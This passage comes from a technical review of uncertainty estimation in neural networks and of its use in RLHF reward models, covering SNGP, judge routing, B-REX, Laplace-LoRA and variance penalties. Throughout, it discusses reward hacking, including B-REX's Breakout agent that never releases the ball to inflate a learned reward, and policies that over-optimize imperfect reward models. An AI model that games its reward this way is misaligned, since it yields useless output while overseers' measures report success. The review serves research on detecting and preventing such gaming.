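The mean returns to its prior value of 0 because every kernel value shrinks to 0, so the confidence would fall to 0.5 even without the correction.

The version with random features doesn't fully share this property, because a cosine keeps oscillating at any distance. The feature vector's length is at most √2·σ, so the logit is bounded by √2·σ times the length of β, but it need not approach zero. With D = 1,024 and σ = 1, the approximate kernel between two distant inputs typically differs from zero by about 0.03. Beyond a distance of about 2.6, this error is usually larger than the true kernel. In the example above, it would make the mean logit fluctuate by about 0.06. With many training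 examples, the errors can add up to more.

The variance is also only an approximation. A finite set of features has a finite number of directions, so enough varied training data can reduce the variance in every direction, even for inputs unlike any in the data.

Liu and colleagues prove that SNGP's predictions become uniform far from the training data, but their proof uses the exact kernel and assumes that the hidden layers preserve distance. In their one-dimensional test, an exact Gaussian process returned to a mean of zero between and beyond two clusters of data. The random-feature version did too, but with added periodic fluctuations. More accurate random features did not meaningfully improve performance in their preliminary experiments, but these did not specifically test extreme inputs.

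### Two moons with each part removed

To see what each part contributes, the researchers trained residual networks on two interleaved half-moons, with 500 points per class. They then plotted the networks' confidence across the plane, including an area with a third group of points left out of training.

| Network | Hidden features | Confidence away from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | unseen points collapse onto familiar ones | high |
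| Spectral normalization only | more faithful to the input | high |
| Gaussian process layer only | still collapsed | high in places, especially near the unseen points |
| Both (SNGP) | more faithful to the input | low |

An ensemble of ten ordinary networks was uncertain mainly along the boundary between the moons and remained confident about the unseen points. SNGP's plot resembled that of an exact Gaussian process. The comparison is visual and has no numerical score, but it supports the claim that both parts are necessary when the hidden layers collapse.

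The example also suits the theory. The network's first layer expands two inputs to 128 dimensions, so it does not have to discard information, and straight-line distance in the plane is a meaningful measure of how unfamiliar an input is. Most image classifiers have neither property.

### Results on images, text and DNA

The main benchmarks used Wide ResNet classifiers for images, the language model BERT for requests to a chatbot, and a small convolutional network for bacterial DNA. The chatbot data contained 150 kinds of request, plus 1,500 requests that fit none of them. The DNA classifier was trained on ten classes of bacteria and then tested on sequences from 60 others.

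The table gives the chance, averaged over ten runs, that a familiar input receives higher confidence than an unfamiliar one.

| Familiar / unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary | Spectral normalization only | GP layer only | SNGP | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 94.6% | 94.5% | 96.4% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 89.4% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100 / house numbers | 79.9% | 79.8% | 83.5% | 84.6% | 81.2% |
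| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 79.3% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 81.4% |
| Chatbot requests / out of scope | 89.7% | 92.2% | 94.1% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Known / unknown bacteria | 64.0% | 65.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% | 67.1% |

On images, almost all the improvement came from the output layer. Adding spectral normalization as well made no clear difference on CIFAR-10, and the gain of about one point in separating CIFAR-100 from house numbers is smaller than the variation between runs. This fits the loose bound of 6. Spectral normalization mattered more for the chatbot, where it raised the figure from 94.1% to 96.9%. But the researchers normalized only one layer there, because they found BERT's pretraining already preserved distances well enough, so the general bound for residual networks can't explain the gain.

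SNGP was almost as accurate as the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, it classified 95.7% of test images correctly, compared with 95.8%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the figures were 76.1% and 76.2%. An ensemble reached 77.9% on ImageNet but needed several complete networks.

An ensemble of SNGP networks did better than either method alone, reaching 96.7% on CIFAR-10 against house numbers and 97.3% on the chatbot requests. This makes sense because SNGP trains a single set of hidden features, whereas the members of an ensemble can learn different ones.

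These benchmarks support SNGP as a detector of unfamiliar images and text, but none of them moved inputs far outside their normal range, which is the case that motivates the theory. The closest test used random Gaussian noise, which SNGP separated from CIFAR-10 images 99.9% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the ordinary network.

### Regression and learned rewards

For regression with squared error, the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) disappears and the covariance comes from

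Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ.

In regression, the network outputs a mean and a variance directly, without correcting a logit. Each training example counts equally, whatever its label. The formula sets the variance of the label noise to 1, so developers have to rescale the targets or estimate the noise for the error bars to be meaningful.

This version would suit a reward learned from numerical ratings, but a reward learned from comparisons needs a version for preferences. Liu and colleagues tested regression only on the small one-dimensional problem, so the conclusions about rewards are inferred from the formulas.

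The minimax argument has to be modified for reward functions. If a reward can take any value, the worst-case squared error is infinite for every prediction, so no prediction is best. If ratings run from 1 to 10, the best worst-case prediction is the midpoint, 5.5. This minimizes the largest possible error but isn't cautious, because an agent would prefer an unfamiliar state with a predicted rating of 5.5 to a familiar one rated 3.

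The fallback value depends on which rating zero represents. Developers often subtract the average rating from their targets before training, and the exact Gaussian process would then return to the average far from the data. If they subtracted the lowest rating, 1, it would return to that rating instead, and the agent would have no reason to seek unfamiliar states. Developers can't set a fallback value this way with a ReLU output layer, because moving zero doesn't change the layer's slope far from the data. With random features, predictions would still fluctuate around the fallback value, and an agent could search for the peaks.

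Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared SNGP with other methods for regression, including the thesis's own method, LUNA, which trains a set of functions to fit the data but extrapolate differently. When Lorsung transferred the learned features to a new synthetic dataset, LUNA assigned higher probability to the correct values than SNGP did, whatever the number of features. Lorsung notes that this probability measures how well the predictions match the data, not whether the model detects where data are scarce.

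### DUQ and DUE

Two related methods also estimate uncertainty from distances in a single network's features. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), from 2020, learns a central point for each class and measures an input's distance to the nearest one with a radial basis function. During training, it penalizes the network when its output changes too much or too little as the input changes, instead of using spectral normalization.

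Liu and colleagues found that this penalty could make training unstable and restrict the network too much on harder tasks. They tested it with SNGP's output layer because DUQ's own layer is difficult to train with many classes. The combination scored 93.9% at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers and 77.7% at distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from them, both below the ordinary network's scores. The test therefore evaluates the penalty rather than DUQ as originally designed.

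Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), from 2021, keeps a Gaussian process as its output layer but summarizes the training data with a limited number of learned reference points. This avoids the periodic fluctuations of random cosines but makes the predictions depend on where training places the reference points. In a one-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues, a Gaussian process of this type did not return to zero between or beyond the clusters, although they note that newer versions may solve this.

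The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still describes SNGP as one of the strongest single-network methods. SNGP matches an ensemble according to the survey's text, but has a slightly lower rating in the summary table. The table rates DUQ and DUE as highly as ensembles for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it rates them jointly with a third method, and that method's paper is the main evidence cited.

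### Calibration under shift and sensitivity to settings

A model that detects unfamiliar inputs can still predict the wrong probabilities for them. Liu and colleagues measured calibration error on ordinary test images and on versions with blur, noise and other corruptions.

| Dataset | Ordinary: clean / corrupted | SNGP: clean / corrupted | Ensemble: clean / corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.8% / 15.3% | 1.7% / 9.9% | 1.1% / 9.2% |
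| CIFAR-100 | 10.7% / 25.8% | 3.0% / 6.0% | 4.1% / 14.6% |
| ImageNet | 3.2% / 10.3% | 1.3% / 4.5% | 1.7% / 4.7% |

SNGP was much better calibrated than the ordinary network, but its error still rose two- to sixfold when the images were corrupted. One reason may be that developers choose the scale σ on familiar held-out images, where it acts much like the temperature in temperature scaling. A scale chosen this way may not suit a different kind of image.

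Combining methods can also worsen calibration. Adding Monte Carlo dropout to SNGP raised its calibration error on clean CIFAR-100 images from 3.0% to 12.8%, although the paper's text says the combination improved every measure.

Across tasks, the bound c ranged from 0.95 to 10, and the best value of σ ranged from 0.001 for DNA to 30 for an ensemble on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues recommend searching for the smallest c that preserves accuracy. That search requires only familiar data, but accuracy on familiar data doesn't show whether the features have collapsed for unfamiliar inputs. The 2026 survey also reports a 2022 warning that uncertainty estimates from single networks depend heavily on architecture and training choices.

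### When distance is a poor guide to error

Preserving more information in the features does not necessarily make distance more useful. Liu and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar images with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to their usual spread. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, this worked 89.1% of the time with an ordinary network's features but only 74.2% with SNGP's. On CIFAR-100 against house numbers, SNGP's 53.3% was little better than guessing. They suspect that SNGP preserves background details, which add to the distance without indicating a new kind of object. Subtracting the distance to an average over all classes raised SNGP's result on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 74.2% to 89.9%.

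In September 2026, Rocha and colleagues constructed a case in which distance ranks inputs in the wrong order. The target was a "chirp", a wave whose ripples get closer together further from the centre:

f(x, y) = sin(x² + y²).

The 1,200 training points came from a quarter ring with radii between 1 and 2.2, and the test points had radii between 2.2 and 4. The sine repeats whenever x² + y² increases by 2π, about 6.28. A test point at radius 3, where x² + y² = 9, therefore has the same value as a training point at a radius of about 1.65, where x² + y² = 2.72. Anyone who knows that the function repeats can work out the value at such a test point from the training data. This was possible for 56.3% of the test points, mostly at radii of about 2.7 to 3.3 and 3.7 to 4. The other 43.7% fell on parts of the wave that the training data did not cover.

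The answerable points were on average 1.16 from the nearest training example, compared with 0.82 for the others. An ensemble of six networks also disagreed more about the answerable points, by 0.78 compared with 0.57. In a random pair with one point of each kind, the answerable one looks more uncertain 69% of the time by distance and 67% of the time by disagreement. A system that declined to answer for points far from the training data would therefore reject many that the data could settle.

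The ensemble's average error was 4.43 on the answerable points and 4.21 on the others, although the true function stays between −1 and 1. Its members' disagreement was only about a quarter of its error, so it was far too confident. In a separate test with the target 1/r², where r is the distance from the centre, the disagreement was 9% of the error. Rocha and colleagues explain that all the ReLU networks continued in straight lines in much the same direction, so their agreement was no evidence that they were right.

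A program that searched for formulas recovered sin(x² + y²) from the training points, and its answers on the 56.3% were correct to within rounding error. But its available operations included sine, and when the researchers removed it, the program returned a wrong formula.

The test did not include SNGP, and it used a single function chosen because it repeats. Whether a warning at radius 3 is correct also depends on whose errors the uncertainty should describe. It would be a false alarm for the formula but correct for the neural networks, which had not learned that the function repeats and were about equally wrong everywhere outside the ring. Distance can indicate that a fitted network is extrapolating, but not whether the training data already contain the answer.

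## Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

Researchers have used a reward model's uncertainty estimates to subtract a penalty from the reward, to decide when to replace the score with a more reliable judgment, and to check the finished agent without changing the reward. The estimates often identified unreliable scores, but few of the tests let an agent search hard for responses with high scores and low estimated uncertainty.

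### A preference model with a stronger judge behind it

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied SNGP to a preference model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model takes a prompt and two responses and outputs one logit indicating which response is better. The researchers trained it on 6,766 comparisons from HelpSteer2-Preference, presenting each pair of responses in both orders so that the model would not learn to favour one position.

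The SNGP output layer computes a logit g from 4,096 random cosine features φ, and its output weights have a covariance matrix Σ. The uncertainty score is

u = √(1 + 10·φᵀΣφ),

and the model's estimate of the reward difference is g/u. A variance of zero gives u = 1. At u = 1.4, a logit of 2 shrinks to 1.43, which lowers the predicted preference from 0.88 to 0.81.

The system uses g/u when u is below a threshold. When u is above it, the system sends the comparison to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, which writes out its reasoning and then picks the better response or declares a tie. During policy training, the system converts this verdict into a reward difference of 2, −2 or 0.

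Xu, Lu and colleagues choose which comparisons to send to a better judge based on the uncertainty estimate u, not on how close the preference is to 0.5. A preference near 0.5 can mean that raters disagree, which a better judge can't change. A high u should mean that the training data contained few similar comparisons, so a judge that generalizes better may help.

### What remains of the distance guarantee

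The paper's main text describes spectral normalization in the "transformer blocks", but its appendix specifies only a linear layer in the last decoder block, with a bound of 1. The guarantee against feature collapse therefore doesn't apply. It requires every block to add a correction that changes by less than the distance between the block's inputs, and 31 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 blocks have no such limit. In the last block, bounding one matrix doesn't control the attention layer. Even if it did, a bound of 1 would only guarantee that outputs are at least 1 − 1 = 0 times as far apart as inputs, so different inputs could still produce the same output.

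The output layer still measures distance between hidden states, so u can rise in response to an unfamiliar comparison only if the earlier layers give that comparison an unusual hidden state. Liu and colleagues also normalized only one layer of BERT and still detected out-of-scope requests better, so the method can work without the guarantee. But without the guarantee, the support for the method is purely experimental, and Xu, Lu and colleagues did not compare their model with a version that lacked the normalization.

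The experiments tested text that was only moderately unfamiliar by the model's own measure, u, and not the extreme inputs for which distance awareness matters most. The variance of a weight is 1,000 in a direction about which the data provide no information, so a completely unfamiliar input would have a u of about 100. No benchmark comparison went to the judge when the threshold was 10, so every comparison had a u below 10. The thresholds that did send comparisons to the judge were between 1.2 and 1.45.

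### Accuracy at different levels of uncertainty

The researchers used two benchmarks, RewardBench, with 2,985 comparisons, and RM-Bench, with 11,943 comparisons in which judging by style often gives the wrong answer. They divided each benchmark into ten equal groups by u, and accuracy tended to fall as u rose. The p-values were below 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻¹³⁶, partly because the benchmarks are large. If the researchers computed them on individual comparisons, these p-values correspond to rank correlations of only about −0.2. RM-Bench also takes nine comparisons from each of its 1,327 prompts, so its comparisons aren't independent.

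A more practical test is whether u identifies the comparisons worth sending to the judge. The table compares routing by uncertainty with sending the same number of comparisons chosen at random.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, chosen by uncertainty | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
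| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | all | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | all | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5% to the judge achieved 86% of the improvement from sending everything, while random selection achieved 36%. On RM-Bench, the corresponding figures were 69% and 45%.

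The judge took longer over the uncertain comparisons, so the same number of calls took more time when routing by uncertainty than when routing at random. Routing by uncertainty still had a clear advantage on RewardBench, where it reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1%. The advantage was smaller on RM-Bench, where routing by uncertainty reached 76.6% in 2,200 seconds. Random routing reached 73.5% in 1,979 seconds and 77.1% in 2,615 seconds.

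Random selection is an easy baseline to beat. An obvious alternative is to send the judge the comparisons whose predicted preference is closest to 0.5, which an ordinary preference model can do without an SNGP layer. The paper doesn't test this, so its results show that u is useful but not that distance awareness is the reason. Adding the SNGP layer didn't reduce accuracy by much. For comparison, a standard preference model without the layer scored 87.7% on RewardBench and 68.7% on RM-Bench.

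### Routing during policy training

Xu, Lu and colleagues used these comparisons to train a language model with an algorithm called RLOO. The language model writes four responses to each prompt, and the advantage of a response is its average reward difference from the other three. RLOO then makes responses with positive advantages more likely.

Suppose response A beats the other three by 1, 0.5 and 1.5, which gives it an advantage of 1. If the third comparison is uncertain and the judge chooses the other response, −2 replaces 1.5 and A's advantage becomes −0.17. The replacement is never larger than 2 in size, however extreme the original difference was, so an exaggerated score can do little harm if u exceeds the threshold.

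The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one pass through 19,456 prompts and evaluated it on three benchmarks that use a strong language model to judge the answers.

| Comparisons sent to the judge | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| none | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| 6.6%, by uncertainty | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
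| 9.0%, by uncertainty | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| 18.3%, by uncertainty | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| 6.4%, at random | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| 9.3%, at random | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
| 17.5%, at random | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Routing by uncertainty beat random routing in eight of the nine matched comparisons, but the differences are small. The largest improvement over no routing on Arena-Hard is 1.7 points, and each score has a confidence interval of about plus or minus two points. Randomly routing 6.4% of comparisons to the judge did worse on Arena-Hard than no routing, even though the judge is much more accurate than the preference model. This suggests that differences of one or two points may be noise.

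The experiment is also a weak test of protection against reward hacking, because there was little sign of hacking to prevent. Without routing, the language model improved on all three benchmarks, and its AlpacaEval responses became about 7% shorter, so it had not learned to pad them.

Longer training would probably produce less familiar responses, so more comparisons would exceed a fixed threshold. The paper suggests adjusting the threshold during training to limit the number of judge requests. If developers raised it to stay within that limit, the system would accept more of the preference model's scores just as they became less reliable.

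### The undetermined constant

Xu, Lu and colleagues chose a preference model because they consider uncertainty ill-defined for a reward model that scores one response at a time. Even infinitely many comparisons would determine the scores for each prompt only up to an arbitrary constant. They argue that this makes it hard to choose a prior for the reward, and that scores from several reward models may vary widely only because the models have different constants.

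Suppose one reward model scores responses A and B as 3 and 1, and another scores them as 13 and 11. Both models score A 2 points higher than B, although the 10-point difference between their scores for each response looks like great uncertainty.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes how this harms ensembles. Suppose one model scores two responses 3 and 1, and a second scores them 11 and 13. The models rank the responses in opposite orders, but taking the lower score for each response as a precaution would still give 3 and 1, because the first model's scores are lower for both. The second model would have no influence, so the ensemble would offer no protection.

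As a remedy, the same paper adds a small multiple of (r(chosen) + r(rejected))² to the training loss, which pulls the average score of each pair toward zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same term to train its ensembles and calls it a crucial but often overlooked step.

The objection applies to the variance of a single score. It does not apply to the variance of the difference between two responses to the same prompt, because the constant cancels. *RewardUQ*'s Bayesian linear head makes this easy to see. It multiplies a response's features z by Gaussian weights whose inverse covariance is

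H = λI + Σ (z_chosen − z_rejected)(z_chosen − z_rejected)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training comparisons. If a feature depends only on the prompt, it has the same value for both responses. Its difference is always zero, so the comparisons never reduce the uncertainty about its weight.

Suppose one feature is the same for every response to a prompt and another depends on the response. Let λ be 1, and let the comparisons add 100 to H for the second feature, so that the two weights have variances of 1 and 1/101. The reward of a response with features (5, 2) then has a standard deviation of about 5, but the difference between its reward and that of a response with features (5, 1) has a standard deviation of only about 0.1. *RewardUQ* calculates a separate interval for each response, so it would treat this comparison as highly uncertain even though the model estimates the difference precisely.

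RLOO and selecting the best of several responses both use only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. A reward model that scores one response at a time could therefore have supplied the uncertainty that Xu, Lu and colleagues needed, as long as they calculated it for those differences. A preference model also needs a prior, just as a reward model does. Xu, Lu and colleagues describe its output as unique only within the range of the data, and outside that range it depends on assumptions.

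The constant does matter when a system compares scores across prompts, for example by rejecting every response below a fixed score. It also matters for robots and games in which the agent accumulates reward at every step. If raters compare clips of equal length, a constant added to each step cancels out in the comparisons but remains in the agent's total. If the constant is positive, the agent can then raise its total by making the game last longer.

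### B-REX: checking finished agents

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested an agent that exploits game length in this way. Their method, B-REX, starts from a T-REX reward network for an Atari game and fixes every layer except the last, which weights 65 features. It then generates 100,000 sets of weights for that layer by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Each step proposes a small random change to the weights and is more likely to accept it if the new weights fit the ranking of the demonstrations well. This takes about five minutes on a laptop because B-REX adds up each demonstration's features only once.

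The researchers evaluated an agent by letting it play 30 games and calculating its average feature totals, Φ. Each set of weights gives one estimate of the agent's total reward, w·Φ. The 5th percentile of these estimates is a pessimistic bound. If the posterior is accurate, the true total has a 95% chance of being higher.

In Breakout, the player releases a ball and bounces it against bricks. Brown and Niekum evaluated an agent that never releases the ball. It scores nothing, but the game continues for 99,994 steps before the emulator times out, so even a tiny positive reward per step adds up. The table compares the estimates with true game scores, which are on a different scale, so only the order within each game matters.

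| Game | Agent | Mean estimate | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | never releases the ball | 6,256 | −135 | 0 |
| Breakout | trained on the most probable reward | 2,030 | 76 | 420 |
| Beam Rider | partly trained on the true score | 21 | 10 | 2,619 |
| Beam Rider | trained on the mean reward | 97 | 61 | 879 |
| Enduro | barely trained on the true score | −12 | −163 | 8 |
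| Enduro | trained on the most probable reward | 209 | −177 | 570 |

In Breakout, the useless agent ranks first of the seven agents tested by the mean estimate but last by the 5th percentile, so the uncertainty estimate can be used to detect its false high score.

The bound failed in other games. In Beam Rider, it ranked an agent trained on the learned reward far above one whose true score was three times as high. Nearly all the sampled rewards evidently shared the same error, so no percentile could reveal it. In Enduro, the best agent had a lower bound than an agent that scored almost nothing. Good play lasts longer in Enduro (8,092 steps compared with 3,322), so uncertainty about the reward per step probably lowered the better agent's bound, as it had for the useless agent in Breakout. Brown and Niekum suspect that the features had overfitted the rankings.

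B-REX does not change the reward or subtract a penalty. The researchers used PPO to train agents on either the mean reward or the most probable one, and the better of the two outscored T-REX in three of five games. These agents optimized the learned reward strongly, but none optimized the pessimistic bound, which the researchers left for future work.

### Laplace-LoRA: subtracting a penalty

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* includes the reward model's uncertainty in the score. Its reward models use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. A Laplace approximation over the added weights gives each response a mean reward and a variance. The adjusted score is the mean minus k standard deviations, or the mean minus k times the variance.

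The choice between these penalties affects extrapolation. In the speed example with uncertain weights, a penalty of k standard deviations reversed the trend only if k was above 0.71. A penalty of k times the variance eventually reverses the trend for any positive k, because the variance of 0.02d² grows faster than the mean difference of 0.1d. With this penalty, the adjusted difference peaks at a speed of 35 when k = 0.1 and at 12.5 when k = 1.

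The "gold" reward model, with 7 billion parameters, labelled the comparisons for a reward model with 70 million. A language model then wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The small reward model ranked n of the responses to each prompt, and the researchers measured the gold score of the top one.

With the ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell as n grew. Both penalties reduced this decline, and the variance penalty may have been slightly better when n was small. An ensemble of reward models also did much better than a single ordinary one, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't tabulate them.

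The paper's conclusion says the method also works in reinforcement learning, but the results section covers only best-of-n selection. The repetitive answer about companies ensuring compliance came from reinforcement learning, so the paper's results do not show that the penalty would have prevented it.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give a theoretical reason to penalize variance. They imagine an adversary who can make the reward worse than the model's estimate but pays a cost for departing from the estimated distribution. If that distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the worst case is

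μ − σ²/(2β),

where β sets the adversary's cost. They suggest using the same β that controls how far policy training may move from the reference model, which removes the need to tune k separately.

This default can make the penalty severe. Xu, Lu and colleagues trained with β = 0.01, which would make k equal to 50. In the speed example, the agent would then stop at a speed of 10.05. The formula can also be too pessimistic when the distribution isn't Gaussian. If eight members of an ensemble give a response a score of 5 and two give it −1, then with β = 0.5 the formula gives −2.6, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues emphasize that the penalty is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate it uses. *Helping or Herding?* found that members of an ensemble can share errors, which keeps their variance low.

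### Caution: predicting the reward model's features

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a prediction error instead of the variance. They freeze a reward model and train a second, smaller network to predict the features in one of the reward model's hidden layers, using ordinary responses from the language model and no human labels. The second network should predict these features less accurately for unusual responses than for typical ones, so the method subtracts a multiple of that network's squared error from the reward.

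Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, wrote up to 512 responses to each question, and each method selected one. The second network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard is mostly not mathematical. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of responses, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Questions | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
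|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 81.3% / 80.3% | 82.6% / 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 12.3% / 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 22.9% / 22.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination largely prevented the fall in accuracy. According to the paper's text, accuracy kept rising with the number of responses, but the table shows a small drop from 82.6% to 81.1%.

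On the other two sets, the penalty worked best without the reward. The penalty alone picks the response whose features the second network predicts best, which is usually a typical one. Its success shows how bad the reward model was on these questions, but not that the penalty can correct such a model. When the researchers combined the reward and the penalty, accuracy on BigBench-Hard still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%.

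One example suggests that the penalty partly detects formatting. Of 1,000 responses to a word problem, the one with the highest reward gave a wrong answer and ignored the required answer format. The penalty moved it from first place to 996th. On another problem, the penalty raised a correct, properly formatted response from 976th to first. The paper describes the penalty as favouring compliance with the format.

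In a further test, the second network predicted the features of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's. Accuracy at 512 responses was then at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original method. In another test, a larger predictor that matched the reward model's features more closely gave slightly worse selections than a lightweight one (80.2% compared with 82.2%). The paper's explanation is that the larger predictor had also become too good at predicting unusual responses, so its errors on them no longer stood out.

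### How hard the tests searched

| Design | Use of the uncertainty | Search in the test |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP preference model | defers to another judge | one pass of policy training |
| B-REX | checks finished agents | full training on the reward, none on the bound |
| Laplace-LoRA | subtracts a penalty | best of up to 12,500 responses |
| Caution | subtracts a penalty | best of up to 512 responses |

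Best-of-n selection is a limited search because it can only choose among responses that the original language model generates. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the selected responses' distribution from the original is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 5.2 for 512 responses and 8.4 for 12,500, so generating 24 times as many responses raises it by only 3.2.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself and can make a very rare response common. If the penalty is part of the reward, training also pushes the model toward unfamiliar responses that the penalty misses. Tien and colleagues saw something similar with the robot arm, which performed worse when they added a penalty based on a trained classifier. Neither Laplace-LoRA nor caution has results from such a test.

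*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* penalizes unusual responses during policy training and reports that this reduces reward hacking. The penalty depends on how far a response's internal features lie from those of ordinary responses, relative to their usual spread. The paper justifies it with a worst-case argument that assumes the reward is linear in these features, with uncertain weights. In that argument, the penalty grows in proportion to the distance, so it has the same weakness as a penalty of k standard deviations.

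### Comparisons and new designs from 2026

*RewardUQ* compared four kinds of uncertainty estimate on reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters: ensembles of small output networks, ensembles of LoRA adapters, dropout, and the Bayesian linear head. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but not all. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen improved a lot when it had already been fine-tuned as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The study left out reinforcement learning to examine the estimates in isolation, so its ranking doesn't show which method would best withstand optimization.

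*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a reward less weight as its uncertainty rises. It counts both lack of data and disagreement between raters as uncertainty. The undetermined constant matters for any method that multiplies a reward by such a weight, because the constant can change the reward's sign. Halving a reward from 4 to 2 makes a response less attractive, but halving it from −4 to −2 makes the response more attractive. Subtracting a penalty avoids this problem.

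*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward from a sparse set of non-negative factors and models uncertainty about both the factors and their weights. The paper reports less over-optimization than with earlier methods. A response that activates none of the factors gets a reward of zero, the lowest possible value, which is a safer fallback than an average score. But the factors have no upper limit, so an unfamiliar response that strongly activates one could still score very highly.

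Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, address the fact that the usual loss keeps falling as the gap between two rewards widens. Their model outputs a distribution over the preference probability, and its loss includes a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from a uniform distribution. They prove that the best predicted preference for a training pair is

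(1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ),

which is always below 1. With λ = 0.5 it is 0.75, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1. The model also outputs a confidence score, but this comes from an ordinary output layer, and nothing in the loss makes it fall with distance from the training data. The theorem limits the gap that training aims for on the pairs it sees. It places no limit on the gap that the network extrapolates to elsewhere.
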